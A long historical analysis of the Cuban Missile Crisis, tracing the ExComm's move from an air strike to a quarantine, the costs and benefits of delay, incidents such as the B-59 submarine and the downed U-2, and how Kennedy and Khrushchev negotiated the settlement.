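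Robert Kennedy called the blockade "a very slow death" because he expected it to drag on for months, with constant arguments over searches of Soviet ships. The president objected that the Soviets could keep working with the equipment they already had. Khrushchev could also respond by blockading Berlin.

The tape kept running after the president left the room. Bundy asked who favoured a blockade without a strike, and Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy each said that they did. Robert Kennedy then pressed McNamara on whether they would let the Soviets go on building missiles. McNamara admitted that construction would continue and said, "Then you talk."

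McNamara defended the blockade by comparing the best outcome of each course. After a successful air strike, he thought, the United States would at least lose its missiles in Turkey and Italy, perhaps because the Soviets had destroyed them, and the alliance might split. After a successful blockade it would also lose those missiles, but by agreement and with the alliance intact. He could imagine much worse endings for both. His argument was strong because it did not depend on the blockade working smoothly, since the strike would do more harm even if everything went well.

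That night Kennedy called his advisers to the White House residence, since an evening meeting in the West Wing might have alerted reporters. The residence had no microphones, so he recorded his recollection of the meeting afterwards. He said that opinion had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade. The consensus was to begin on Sunday night by blockading only offensive weapons, and to tighten the blockade if necessary. Kennedy was anxious to avoid declaring war, because he wanted people to see the blockade as a limited measure with a limited purpose.

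Kennedy's dictation also records the best case for accepting the missiles. Bundy argued that any action would bring a reprisal against Berlin, for which the allies would blame Washington. He preferred to take note of the missiles and wait for the Berlin crisis he expected anyway. Everyone else answered that inaction would make the Soviets doubt American promises on Berlin, and that the same crisis would come in two or three months, when there would be many more missiles in Cuba.

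Kennedy's dictated record is not perfect. He said that Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense whom he had consulted that evening, was not convinced that any action was desirable. But Lovett recalled in 1964, after rereading his own notes, that he had urged a blockade as the first step. Lovett is probably the better witness to his own advice, even though Kennedy dictated his version within hours.

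### 19 October: the Joint Chiefs make their case

The consensus lasted less than a day. After a sleepless night, Bundy switched from supporting no action to supporting a surprise air strike, because he wanted to present the world with an accomplished fact. Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs at 9:45 that morning, before leaving on another campaign trip.

Taylor told Kennedy that the Chiefs agreed on a surprise attack, continued surveillance and a blockade to keep out replacements, but not on an invasion, which Taylor resisted. Kennedy answered with a long account of the Berlin problem. If he bombed Cuba, Khrushchev could take West Berlin, and Europeans would blame "trigger-happy Americans" for its loss. Kennedy could then respond only with nuclear weapons. If he did nothing, he would face the same trouble over Berlin.

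General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, disagreed with almost all of this. In the transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, he says there is no choice except direct military action. Under a blockade, he argued, the mobile missiles would disappear into the woods, Soviet aircraft would attack, and the United States would drift into war at a disadvantage. He called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", referring to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He didn't expect any reprisal if Washington made it clear it would fight for Berlin. In Lebanon in 1958, he said, the Soviets had backed off when Americans took a strong stand.

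Kennedy did not believe the Soviets could ignore an attack that killed many Russians, any more than he could ignore the missiles. When LeMay told him he was "in a pretty bad fix", Kennedy replied, "You're in there with me."

The fear that the missiles would disappear into the woods was one of the main reasons for insisting on a surprise strike. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the SS-4s and their equipment were far too large to move into dense woods, though American officials took a few more days to understand this.

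Among the other Chiefs, Admiral George Anderson of the Navy said he could carry out a blockade, but that it would confront the Soviet Union rather than Cuba and would do nothing about the weapons already on the island. He added that a complete blockade would be easier than a partial one, which would require his ships to stop and search neutral vessels. Wheeler argued that the safest course for the American people was to do everything: a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion. Each would make it more certain that no missile could be fired from Cuba. Wheeler was right if those missiles were the only danger, but Kennedy was also worried about the Soviet response elsewhere, and a more complete attack was likely to provoke a stronger response.

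General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, made an argument that could support either side. He said the Soviet Union had long aimed far more weapons at the United States from its own territory, and nobody had attacked it for that reason. Kennedy agreed that the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but did not create it. Shoup still wanted a full attack if the government decided to remove the missiles, because a growing force in Cuba would tie down American troops needed elsewhere. After Kennedy left, the tape recorded Shoup complaining, with many expletives, that the administration would act piecemeal.

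The Chiefs did not persuade the president, but Naftali and Zelikow think he left the meeting less sure of the blockade. Before flying to Ohio, he asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open and Robert Kennedy to "pull the group together".

### 19 October: the drafting groups

The advisers met at the State Department all day and into the night, without the president. Bundy, Acheson (a former secretary of state), Dillon, McCone and Taylor favoured an air strike, while McNamara opposed it and Ball wavered. When Bundy said he had spoken to the president, Robert Kennedy grinned and said he had too, then argued that a surprise attack was not in the American tradition.

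Rusk proposed that they divide into two groups, one to develop the blockade and the other the air strike. McNamara had asked for something similar on the 18th, when he complained that they hadn't worked out how the Soviets would respond to each course. Dillon added that they also needed to consider how the United States would respond in turn.

Robert Kennedy's memoir describes the two groups exchanging papers and criticising them. Naftali and Zelikow's summary of the day, which draws on a State Department lawyer's minutes, mentions hours of discussion within and among the groups but no formal exchange. The groups certainly existed, but the evidence that they criticised each other's papers in an organised way is weaker, and depends partly on the memoir, which is unreliable about other meetings.

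On the 18th, several advisers had thought that a blockade would be illegal without a declaration of war. The next day, the government's lawyers removed this obstacle by advising that the president didn't need a declaration. McCone's *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* attributes this advice to Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general. The Organization of American States could authorise the blockade, and Martin predicted that it would. Robert Kennedy stressed that much depended on this forecast, since asking for approval and failing to get it would be disastrous.

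The supporters of a blockade then split over its purpose. McNamara saw it as the opening of a negotiation in which the United States would have to give up at least its missile bases in Turkey and Italy. Others wanted to attach an ultimatum and attack if the Soviets refused to remove their missiles. Dillon's support for this tougher version gave people who wanted a strike a reason to accept the blockade as a first step. McNamara and the military representatives said that a strike might still work after a blockade, though Taylor had doubts, and Robert Kennedy "took particular note of this shift". Kennedy had taken a hard line earlier that day, arguing that it would be better for their children and grandchildren if the United States faced the Soviet threat now rather than later.

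The Pentagon organised its own rival teams. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* contains Anderson's report that McNamara, Taylor and Gilpatric would review plans for a surprise attack, while he led a team on the blockade. Anderson had told McNamara that this meant "locking the barn door after the horse had been stolen". The blockade therefore had a critic in charge of its planning, which may have been a useful check. (A note-taker copied these remarks by hand in 1976 from transcripts that were apparently destroyed later, so the exact words need some caution.)

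### 20 October: the decision

On Saturday morning Robert Kennedy telephoned his brother in Chicago and asked him to return. The president pretended to have a cold and flew back. At 2:30 p.m. he and his advisers held a formal meeting of the National Security Council in the White House residence. It lasted two hours and forty minutes. He had a draft speech by Sorensen announcing a blockade, and he also read Bundy's paper for an air strike.

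McNamara presented the blockade and listed its disadvantages first. It would take a long time to remove the missiles, cause political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weaker. Its advantages were that it would cause the least trouble with the allies, avoid a surprise attack on Cuba, and be less likely to provoke a sudden Soviet response that ended in general war. He estimated that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. He also said that the Chiefs' plan would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Two days earlier, he had estimated that a smaller attack would kill at least several hundred.

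Taylor answered that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would camouflage them and the United States would have to live with them. Kennedy took the point seriously, noting that some fifty missiles could be ready by mid-December and that the group might look back and wish it had acted earlier. Sorensen denied that this was the last chance, since the build-up would stop if Soviet ships respected the blockade. But the blockade would stop only new deliveries, and work could continue on the missiles already ashore. Gilpatric, who seldom said much when McNamara was present, described the choice as one between limited and unlimited force. He was prepared to face an air strike later but opposed starting with one.

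The table shows how some advisers' positions had changed by then. The labels are approximate because several advisers supported more than one option at a time.

| Adviser | 16 to 18 October | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Raised the blockade; briefly favoured invasion over a limited strike; then leaned to the blockade | Blockade leading to talks | Blockade, then a trade of missile bases |
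| Robert Kennedy | Talked of invasion, then supported a blockade | Blockade as a first step | Blockade, then a strike if work continued |
| Bundy | No action, by the night of the 18th | Surprise air strike | Air strike |
| Dillon | Doubted the value of talking to Khrushchev | Air strike, then a blockade as an ultimatum | Blockade with a strike possible after 72 hours |
| McCone | Feared a negotiating trap | Air strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
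| Rusk | Considered a warning, limited strikes and a declaration of war | Action followed by a pause | Blockade to freeze the build-up |
| Taylor | Wide air attack, then occupation as the lasting answer | Air strike, with doubts about invasion | Air strike |

Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare an air strike that could follow by Monday or Tuesday. He wanted the strike plans to cover only the missiles and their sites, against Taylor's repeated advice. He sharply rejected Stevenson's proposal to offer up the Guantánamo base, and he would not open with an offer to remove the missiles in Turkey, though he was willing to discuss them if the Soviets raised the subject. The blockade would leave out fuel at first so it would not look like an attempt to bring down Castro. Rusk preferred to call it a quarantine, a word a State Department lawyer had suggested two days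 earlier.

Taylor told the Chiefs that this had not been "one of our better days", and that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast the decisive votes. Naftali and Zelikow think instead that Kennedy chose the tougher version, which Thompson, Dillon and McCone had urged with Robert Kennedy's support. Their best evidence is that the President telephoned McCone that evening to say he was following McCone's advice. But McCone had asked for a 72-hour ultimatum, and the minutes don't record Kennedy setting any deadline. He may have been trying to keep the support of a worried adviser. His decision was compatible with both versions of the blockade, and he had not yet chosen between them.

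### 21 October: Sweeney's estimate

On Sunday morning Kennedy considered the air strike once more. General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, described his plan, summarised in Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Six aircraft would attack each of the 32 to 36 known launchers, in about 250 sorties, and another 100 sorties would suppress the air defences. Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful", but even under the best conditions he did not expect it to destroy every known missile. According to the notes, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of the total.

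LeMay gave the figure of 90 per cent for the known targets when Taylor asked about the odds at a meeting of the Chiefs that afternoon, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Combined with the 60 per cent estimate, it implies that the first strike would have hit little more than half of all the missiles. In a later recollection, Time's *Oct. 27, 1962*, Sweeney tells Kennedy that there might be "one or two or five left". The notes from the day itself are better evidence, and they don't include that number. Even one surviving missile would have mattered a great deal. Ray Cline of the CIA had told the meeting of 20 October that each warhead could have a yield of two to three megatons.

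Kennedy also gave up the missiles-only strike that he had ordered the planners to prepare the day before. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, a record of the same morning, any strike would also have to include the airfields and some anti-aircraft sites, and there was complete agreement that military action must include an invasion and occupation of Cuba. The small, quick attack that had interested Kennedy since Tuesday was no longer available, and the alternative to the blockade was now a war in Cuba.

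The administration continued to prepare for that war. On Sunday afternoon the military received orders to cut the preparation time for an invasion from seven days to five. Another reason raised for using the word "quarantine" was that it left room to escalate to a "blockade" later. Taylor told the Chiefs that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the people at the White House, and that there would be no air strike, "but it is in the offing." Kennedy announced the quarantine the following evening.

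### Why the blockade won

The order in which the options could be used mattered more than any single argument. Starting with a blockade left Kennedy free to bomb later, but he could not bomb first and then return to a blockade. Robert Kennedy had made this point to Lovett on 18 October, saying that they could always "blow the place up" if they had to, but that if they did so at once they might discover they had used too much force.

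The blockade did keep the harsher options open, but its supporters could overstate this advantage. Those options would get worse, because announcing the blockade would end any chance of surprise and the Soviets would make more missiles ready every day. Taylor was right about that, but he weakened his case by also saying on 20 October that the military could live with 24 hours' notice if it was worthwhile politically. And even with complete surprise, no air strike was certain to destroy all the missiles.

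The blockade also won because people could support it while disagreeing about how it would lead to the removal of the missiles already in Cuba. McNamara and Stevenson expected to trade bases, Rusk wanted to freeze the build-up under United Nations inspection, and Dillon and McCone wanted to threaten an attack. Kennedy did not have to choose among these plans on 20 October, and he said that within a day or two of starting the blockade they would know whether work on the missiles had stopped. The sociologist David Gibson instead attributes the choice to which dangers the group stopped discussing. On either account, the committee had agreed on a first move without agreeing on what to do if Khrushchev kept building.

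## What did delay buy, and what did it cost?

In a television interview broadcast on 17 December 1962, Kennedy said that choosing a quarantine had taken five or six days, and that the fifteen or so people he consulted had often changed their minds. He doubted that they would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if they had been forced to decide on the Wednesday, a day after he learned of the missiles (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962).

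Kennedy also told the interviewers that several members of Congress had suggested a different course when he showed them the evidence on Monday 22 October. He thought they would probably have reached the same decision as he did if they had spent the same five days on it. He couldn't know that, and he was praising his own decision after it had worked. But the tapes of 16 October support what he said about the first 24 hours, since the talk that day was mainly about how much to bomb.

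Kennedy's remark covers only the first week, when the Soviets did not know he had found the missiles. After his speech on 22 October, he delayed action several more times, in much more dangerous conditions.

### The secret week

Kennedy could take six days to decide because neither Khrushchev nor Castro knew that the United States had found the missiles. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, calls this the committee's one great advantage. As long as the Soviets didn't know, they had no reason to hide the missiles, issue threats or offer talks.

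Secrecy forced Kennedy to keep to his public schedule, including campaign trips, and it limited reconnaissance. On 16 October the Joint Chiefs decided against low-level photographic flights over Cuba because, as Naftali and Zelikow report, they feared these would "tip our hand". Kennedy approved about six such flights on 23 October, when secrecy was no longer necessary.

It also helped that many of the missiles were not yet ready, but the group kept deliberating even after it heard that the first ones were operational.

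The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) dates the arrival of Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba to 4 October, ten days before a U-2 photographed the missile sites. The warheads stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. An attack as early as 17 October would therefore have hit an island that already had nuclear warheads. Kennedy's delay did not give the Soviets time to bring those warheads in, although he had no way of knowing that.

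The week produced few new ideas. McNamara described a blockade on the first evening, and Ball wrote a rebuttal of the case for a surprise attack after the first day's discussions. Stevenson soon wrote a memorandum that Sherwin estimates outlined 90 per cent of the steps Kennedy eventually took. ExComm spent most of the extra days examining the air strike, which looked worse to Kennedy the more he learned about it.

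Sherwin thinks Kennedy made up his mind much sooner. He says that within 48 hours of Bundy's first briefing, Kennedy told his brother to back away from military action and persuade the others to support a blockade. If so, the rest of the week went into building agreement. Sherwin's account is hard to reconcile with the tape of 18 October, on which Kennedy suggests announcing the discovery on Friday and bombing on Saturday, or with Kennedy's meeting with General Sweeney on the Sunday. Kennedy probably needed more of the week to decide than Sherwin thinks.

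### From the speech to the first ships

Kennedy announced the quarantine at 7 p.m. on 22 October but did not enforce it for another day and a half. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), he planned to issue the legal proclamation at 6 p.m. on the 23rd and to start stopping ships at dawn on the 24th. The delay gave the Organization of American States time to vote, and its unanimous support gave the administration the legal basis it wanted. It also gave Moscow time to send its ships new orders before any American captain had to stop one.

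Kennedy used the time to have McNamara review again how the Navy would stop and engage ships, a request he made at the committee's second meeting on the 23rd, according to the JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Second Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). His advisers had some reason to expect the Soviets to give way at sea. In JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), McNamara cites an intelligence estimate of 20 October which predicted that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through. That prediction was correct, unlike the September estimate about missiles.

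Enforcement started slowly. According to the Office of the Historian's *Executive Committee record of action, October 25*, the Navy had not boarded any ships when the committee met that day, and a Lebanese vessel it had meant to board had turned back.

The slow start helped Khrushchev. He had called the quarantine illegal, so he could not openly order his captains to respect it without looking weak to the Cubans, the Chinese and his own hardliners. Welch and Blight credit U Thant, the UN secretary-general, with giving him a way out. On 25 October U Thant publicly asked him to keep his ships away from the quarantine line to avoid prejudicing negotiations, and Khrushchev agreed in the name of peace. Agreeing would have been much harder for him after a fight at sea.

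By 27 October Soviet ships were moving towards the line again, the nearest of them the tanker *Graznyy*. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows Robert Kennedy recommending that evening that the Navy leave it alone. The president agreed to let it through if it crossed, but no other Soviet-bloc ship after it, and he could still change his mind until the next day. He also had Stevenson tell U Thant where the tanker was and ask him to remind the Soviets of their promise. Letting the tanker through conceded little, because the list of prohibited cargo did not yet include fuel.

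### The U-2 over Cuba

Kennedy's riskiest delay came after a missile brought down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. Four days earlier, he had approved a plan for such a loss. If a plane was clearly lost to hostile action, he could expect his advisers to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft site most likely to have fired. McNamara could order the retaliation himself if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. If attacks on American planes continued, the committee expected to have to disable all of Cuba's anti-aircraft missiles.

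At 2:03 p.m. on the 27th, a reconnaissance officer told the Joint Chiefs that the plane was 30 to 40 minutes overdue, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. At the committee's four o'clock meeting, Taylor read out a report that the wreckage was on the ground and the pilot was dead. He wanted to bomb the site that had shot the plane down the next day.

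Kennedy put the decision off. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he ordered reconnaissance planes to fly again the next day without a fighter escort, and would decide how to respond once he knew whether the firing had continued and what the Soviets had told U Thant. Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) notes one exception, that American fighters would attack any Soviet-built MiGs that went after the reconnaissance planes. By nine that evening Kennedy had hardened a little. He would destroy the anti-aircraft sites if anyone fired on the planes the next day and he had heard the results of U Thant's talks. He had delayed retaliation by about a day, and Khrushchev gave way within that time.

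Part of the case for waiting was that nobody in Washington knew who had shot down the plane, or why. Hughes, of the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought the Soviets most likely wanted to stop American surveillance and force talks on better terms, but he could not rule out that a MiG had shot down the plane (*Memorandum from Thomas L. Hughes (INR) to Rusk, October 27*). The CIA's *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* (2017), an intelligence memorandum from the crisis that the agency released much later, considers a missile from the site at Banes the more likely cause but leaves open that the pilot had run short of oxygen.

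Sherwin writes that the local commander had fired without authority from Moscow. Retaliation would therefore have punished Khrushchev for something he hadn't ordered. Sherwin also thinks the unauthorised shot helped convince Khrushchev that he was losing control in Cuba, which gave him a reason to end the crisis quickly.

The notes of the Joint Chiefs' own meeting don't support Sherwin's claim that they insistently asked Kennedy to bomb the site and that he refused. When Taylor returned at 6:30 and asked whether they should attack a site, LeMay, like Kennedy, was against it: "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." Wheeler agreed, and feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles in reply. The Chiefs still wanted the full air attack by Monday the 29th and an invasion a week later, but they saw that a single raid would invite retaliation while leaving the missiles in place.

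Robert Kennedy and Dillon both remembered intense pressure to attack after the plane was lost. Welch and Blight found much less of this pressure in the transcript. The committee discussed the shoot-down for several minutes, McNamara said "I think we can forget the U-2 for the moment", and the president steered the talk back to the missiles in Turkey. The administration still used the threat of an attack. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Robert Kennedy told him that night that the military was demanding permission to answer fire with fire, and that the government would have to agree.

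### Construction and pressure

While Kennedy waited, Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites, apparently faster than before. On the evening of 27 October, a briefer told the Joint Chiefs that the day's photographs showed missiles on their launchers with the canvas covers off, and that the Soviets were ready to reload.

Kennedy also expected delay to help the Soviets. That afternoon he predicted that if his next letter to Khrushchev did not mention the American missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev would write back asking for their removal. He expected the exchange to take 24 hours, which the Soviets would use to make more of their missiles in Cuba operational.

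But readiness alone doesn't explain why the committee felt so rushed by then. Welch and Blight point out that the SS-5s would not be ready until December, and that the Soviets may already have had everything they needed to fire the SS-4s. They suggest several other reasons:

- The United States might soon be unable to photograph Cuba without a large attack on its air defences.
- The forces rushed to Florida, some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft, could not stay at peak readiness indefinitely.
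- Foreign support might fade if people came to see a trade for the Turkish missiles as fair.
- The FBI had reported that Soviet officials in New York were preparing to destroy sensitive papers, as if they expected war.

Most of these pressures came from the confrontation rather than from the missiles. In the first week Kennedy could wait without creating new deadlines for himself, but after 22 October his own preparations created them. On the evening of the 27th he called up 24 air reserve squadrons of 14,000 personnel in total, because the invasion plan needed them and McNamara wanted to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Once he had called them up, it would have been more awkward to do nothing with them.

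### Accidents and unauthorised acts

Large forces also went on alert in the second week, and some of them did things that nobody in the White House had ordered. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, sent the order for DEFCON 2 in plain language instead of code so that the Soviets could read it. Garthoff disclosed this at a conference in 1987, saying that Power had decided on his own to "rub the Soviets' noses in their nuclear inferiority". McNamara first learned of it there.

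Welch and Blight fault Power only for sending the message uncoded. Sherwin writes that he also raised the alert level on his own authority, without informing the president. Welch and Blight's account is the safer one to rely on, because Welch edited the record of the conference where Garthoff revealed the message. The Soviets never put their own nuclear forces on a comparable alert, so the message did no visible harm.

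Sherwin also describes a missile test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the crisis. The base fired the missile without first contacting the Pentagon. Nobody dealing with the crisis at the Pentagon seems to have considered that Moscow might mistake the launch for an attack.

On 27 October, the day Anderson died, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia after its pilot made a navigational error while collecting air samples in the Arctic. Soviet fighters took off from a base near Wrangel Island. At 1:41 p.m. McNamara heard that a U-2 was missing off Alaska and left the Chiefs' meeting to tell Rusk. News that Anderson's plane was overdue came 22 minutes later. Rusk expected the Soviets to protest loudly about the Siberian flight, and Kennedy decided to say nothing unless they did. Sherwin thinks somebody should have cancelled the flight, since Moscow could have taken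 it for reconnaissance before an attack.

The most dangerous incident may have happened aboard B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay, in the Arctic, on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans hunting them did not know about these torpedoes. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment on board. The US Navy used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface, a procedure that Kennedy and his advisers had discussed.

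On the evening of 27 October, the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries and came up among American destroyers and aircraft. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Arkhipov later said that planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with powerful searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells, while destroyers cut in front of the boat.

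According to the fullest account of the next few minutes, which the National Security Archive has published, Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and the next day it dived and escaped.

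That version comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines and was not aboard. Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio intercept unit, also said Savitsky had ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, and two other officers on the boat backed his account. None of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke publicly in 1997 he never mentioned a nuclear weapon or his part in stopping its use. He said only that a captain in that position *could* have dived, believed he was at war and used his weapons. He was angry about a newspaper story on the incident and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

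Sherwin gives another account, in which the incident happened at about five in the afternoon, while the Americans were still trying to force the submarine up. He writes that Savitsky loaded the torpedo and came within seconds of launching it. That is hard to reconcile with Ketov's version, in which the order never left the tower. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that the captain of a submarine with a nuclear torpedo was, at least briefly, unable to tell a signal from an attack.

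American forces kept hunting the other submarines after Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, and two of them surfaced under pursuit over the next few days.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how a daily risk of accidents can be set against the benefits of more thought. Suppose that acting today carries a 40 per cent chance of war. After five days of deliberation the committee would find a better course, with only a 20 per cent chance. But on each day of waiting there is a 1 per cent chance that an accident starts a war first. (None of these figures is an estimate for 1962.)

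The chance of getting through five days without an accident is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 per cent. The committee then has an 80 per cent chance of making a decision that avoids war, which brings the overall chance of peace to 76 per cent. The total risk of war from waiting is therefore about 24 per cent, well below 40 per cent, so waiting is the safer choice.

Delay stops being worthwhile when the daily risk, *p*, is high enough to bring the total risk back to 40 per cent. This happens when (1 − *p*)⁵ × 0.8 = 0.6, so *p* is about 5.6 per cent.

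| Daily chance of accidental war | Total chance of war after waiting five days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | Wait |
| 3% | 31% | Wait |
| 5.6% | 40% | No difference |
| 8% | 47% | Act now |

At a daily risk of 1 per cent, five days of deliberation would be worthwhile even if they cut the risk of the final decision only from 40 to 36 per cent. But if the committee took 29 days to reach the better course, the accumulated risk would cancel the whole gain.

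The example treats every day as equally dangerous, which is wrong for October 1962. In the secret week before Kennedy's speech, there was no quarantine line, American forces had not yet gone to DEFCON 3, and Kennedy was learning a great deal. After the speech, the daily risk must have been much higher and further deliberation improved the American plan much less, so the benefit of waiting had to come mainly from Khrushchev changing his mind.

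### The case against waiting

The Joint Chiefs did not accept that acting later would be safer, because they thought every day gave the Soviets more usable missiles and better defences. In the example's terms, they would have said the 40 per cent risk was going up.

In their paper of 27 October, the Joint Chiefs called for "early and timely" execution of the air attack. McNamara asked what that meant, and LeMay answered Sunday or Monday. McNamara said he could accept a recommendation to strike after a reasonable period if work on the missiles did not stop, but not one to attack "now". The Chiefs settled on Monday at the latest, and Taylor read their advice to the committee. Afterwards he told the Chiefs that Kennedy felt time was running out.

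The Chiefs were right that the air strike was becoming a worse option. McNamara told the committee on the afternoon of 27 October that Cuban fire on the reconnaissance planes had made a limited strike impossible, leaving only a major attack followed by an invasion. If Khrushchev had refused every offer, Kennedy would have faced a worse war after eleven days of waiting than he would have on 16 October.

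Delay still helped, partly because weakening the strike did not matter very much. Even with surprise, the strike would have missed some of the missiles. Khrushchev also spent the extra days looking for a way out, which the Chiefs had not expected. He turned ships back, wrote letters and did not put his nuclear forces on high alert. Kennedy's patience could have been disastrous against an opponent who used those days to prepare an attack.

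On 24 October U Thant proposed that the Soviets suspend arms shipments for two to three weeks while the United States suspended the quarantine. Khrushchev accepted at once, but Kennedy refused this delay because it would have let work on the missile sites continue and so weakened his bargaining position. On 27 October he asked U Thant to find out whether the Soviets would immediately stop work and make the weapons inoperable under United Nations supervision, so that the two sides could discuss solutions. U Thant never secured that standstill, and Soviet crews worked on the sites until Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

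## How was the crisis settled, and who knew the terms?

The crisis ended on 28 October. In return for the removal of the Soviet missiles, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. Nine of the thirteen regular members of the ExComm knew about the private promise. Johnson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor did not, and neither did Congress or the Turkish government.

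### The channels between Washington and Moscow

Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other almost every day during the public part of the crisis. Most of their letters were private and went through the embassies, according to Welch and Blight, while others were broadcast by radio. Their correspondence was the most important channel, because only the two leaders could commit their governments, and the public terms of the settlement are in their letters.

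Other exchanges were mainly for show. On 24 and 25 October both leaders answered an open appeal from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In his reply, Khrushchev vaguely proposed a summit and warned that any war would be nuclear from its first hour. Kennedy did not want to commit to early talks.

Also on 24 October, Khrushchev met the American businessman William Knox in Moscow. He told Knox that the missiles in Cuba had warheads and were under strict Soviet control, but he offered no terms. Welch and Blight wondered in 1987 whether he was bluffing about the warheads, but later evidence suggests that he wasn't. The apparently unauthorised attack on a U-2 on 27 October casts some doubt on his claim of strict control.

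U Thant was more useful. He had already given Khrushchev an excuse to keep his ships away from the quarantine line. *Unsung Mediator*, a study of his role, opens with Kennedy's tribute that U Thant had "put the world deeply in his debt". Late on 26 October he also told Stevenson that the United States could guarantee Cuba's territory in exchange for the removal of the missiles, which was close to the eventual public settlement. Stevenson had correctly predicted to the ExComm that morning that the Soviets would ask for such a guarantee and for the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey.

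The best-known informal channel opened the same day. John Scali, who covered the State Department for ABC News, met Alexander Fomin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy, at a Washington restaurant. Bundy and Blight (1987), in *October 27, 1962*, their edition of that day's transcripts, write that Fomin was generally believed to be a senior officer in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. By the American account, he asked whether Washington would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets withdrew their missiles and never replaced them. Scali took the question to Rusk, who sent him back to say that the government was interested and time was short.

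Fomin probably did not speak for Moscow. Years later Fomin, whose real name was Alexander Feklisov, said that the Kremlin had not sent him and that Scali had made the proposal, which Scali vigorously disputed. Which of them made it is hard to know. But even if Fomin did, Khrushchev publicly asked for more the next morning, which would have been strange if he had just sent an agent to ask for less. The conversation still mattered in Washington because Kennedy's advisers used Fomin's clear terms to interpret a much vaguer letter from Khrushchev.

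Robert Kennedy and Ambassador Dobrynin had also met earlier in the crisis, when Kennedy complained at length about Soviet deception. They were an obvious choice to carry a message that neither government wanted to send through ordinary diplomatic channels.

### Khrushchev's two letters

In a long, rambling private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev proposed to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, while the United States would declare that it would not invade or support an invasion. Then, he wrote, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba" would disappear. He never quite said that he would remove the missiles. McNamara reread the letter on 27 October and told the ExComm that it was "twelve pages of fluff" and contained no offer that anybody could sign.

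The public letter reached Washington on the morning of 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the private one. Khrushchev explicitly offered to remove the weapons that Americans considered offensive, but he wanted the United States to remove its "analogous weapons" from Turkey. He also proposed that the United States promise not to invade Cuba and the Soviet Union promise not to invade Turkey. Kennedy first learned of the letter from a news report, which he read aloud, and for some minutes the committee wasn't sure whether the reporter had misdescribed the first letter.

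Nobody knew why the Soviets had raised their demands. Bundy thought that hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev. Thompson believed that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself, without clearing it with his colleagues. He also suspected that the Soviets had misread a speech by the Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, and a 25 October column by the journalist Walter Lippmann as American signals. Lippmann had recommended trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Bundy and Blight still considered the question unsolved 25 years later.

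### Kennedy's case for a trade

The Jupiters had been in Turkey for only a short time. Chang and Kornbluh (1998) date the agreement to deploy them to 28 October 1959 and give June 1961 as the tentative date for the first launch site. Kennedy told the ExComm that his administration had tried to get the missiles out the year before because they were "not militarily useful". He thought the Soviet proposal would look like a very fair trade "to any man at the United Nations or any other rational man".

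Kennedy also worried that if he refused the trade, he would have to bomb or invade Cuba, and Khrushchev might reply by taking Berlin or striking Turkey. The allies who were telling him to reject the trade had not understood this, because they thought the alternative was a longer quarantine. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said, predicting that they would later wish he had accepted. Later in the day he added that if the record showed he could have had the Soviet missiles removed by giving up the Jupiters, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

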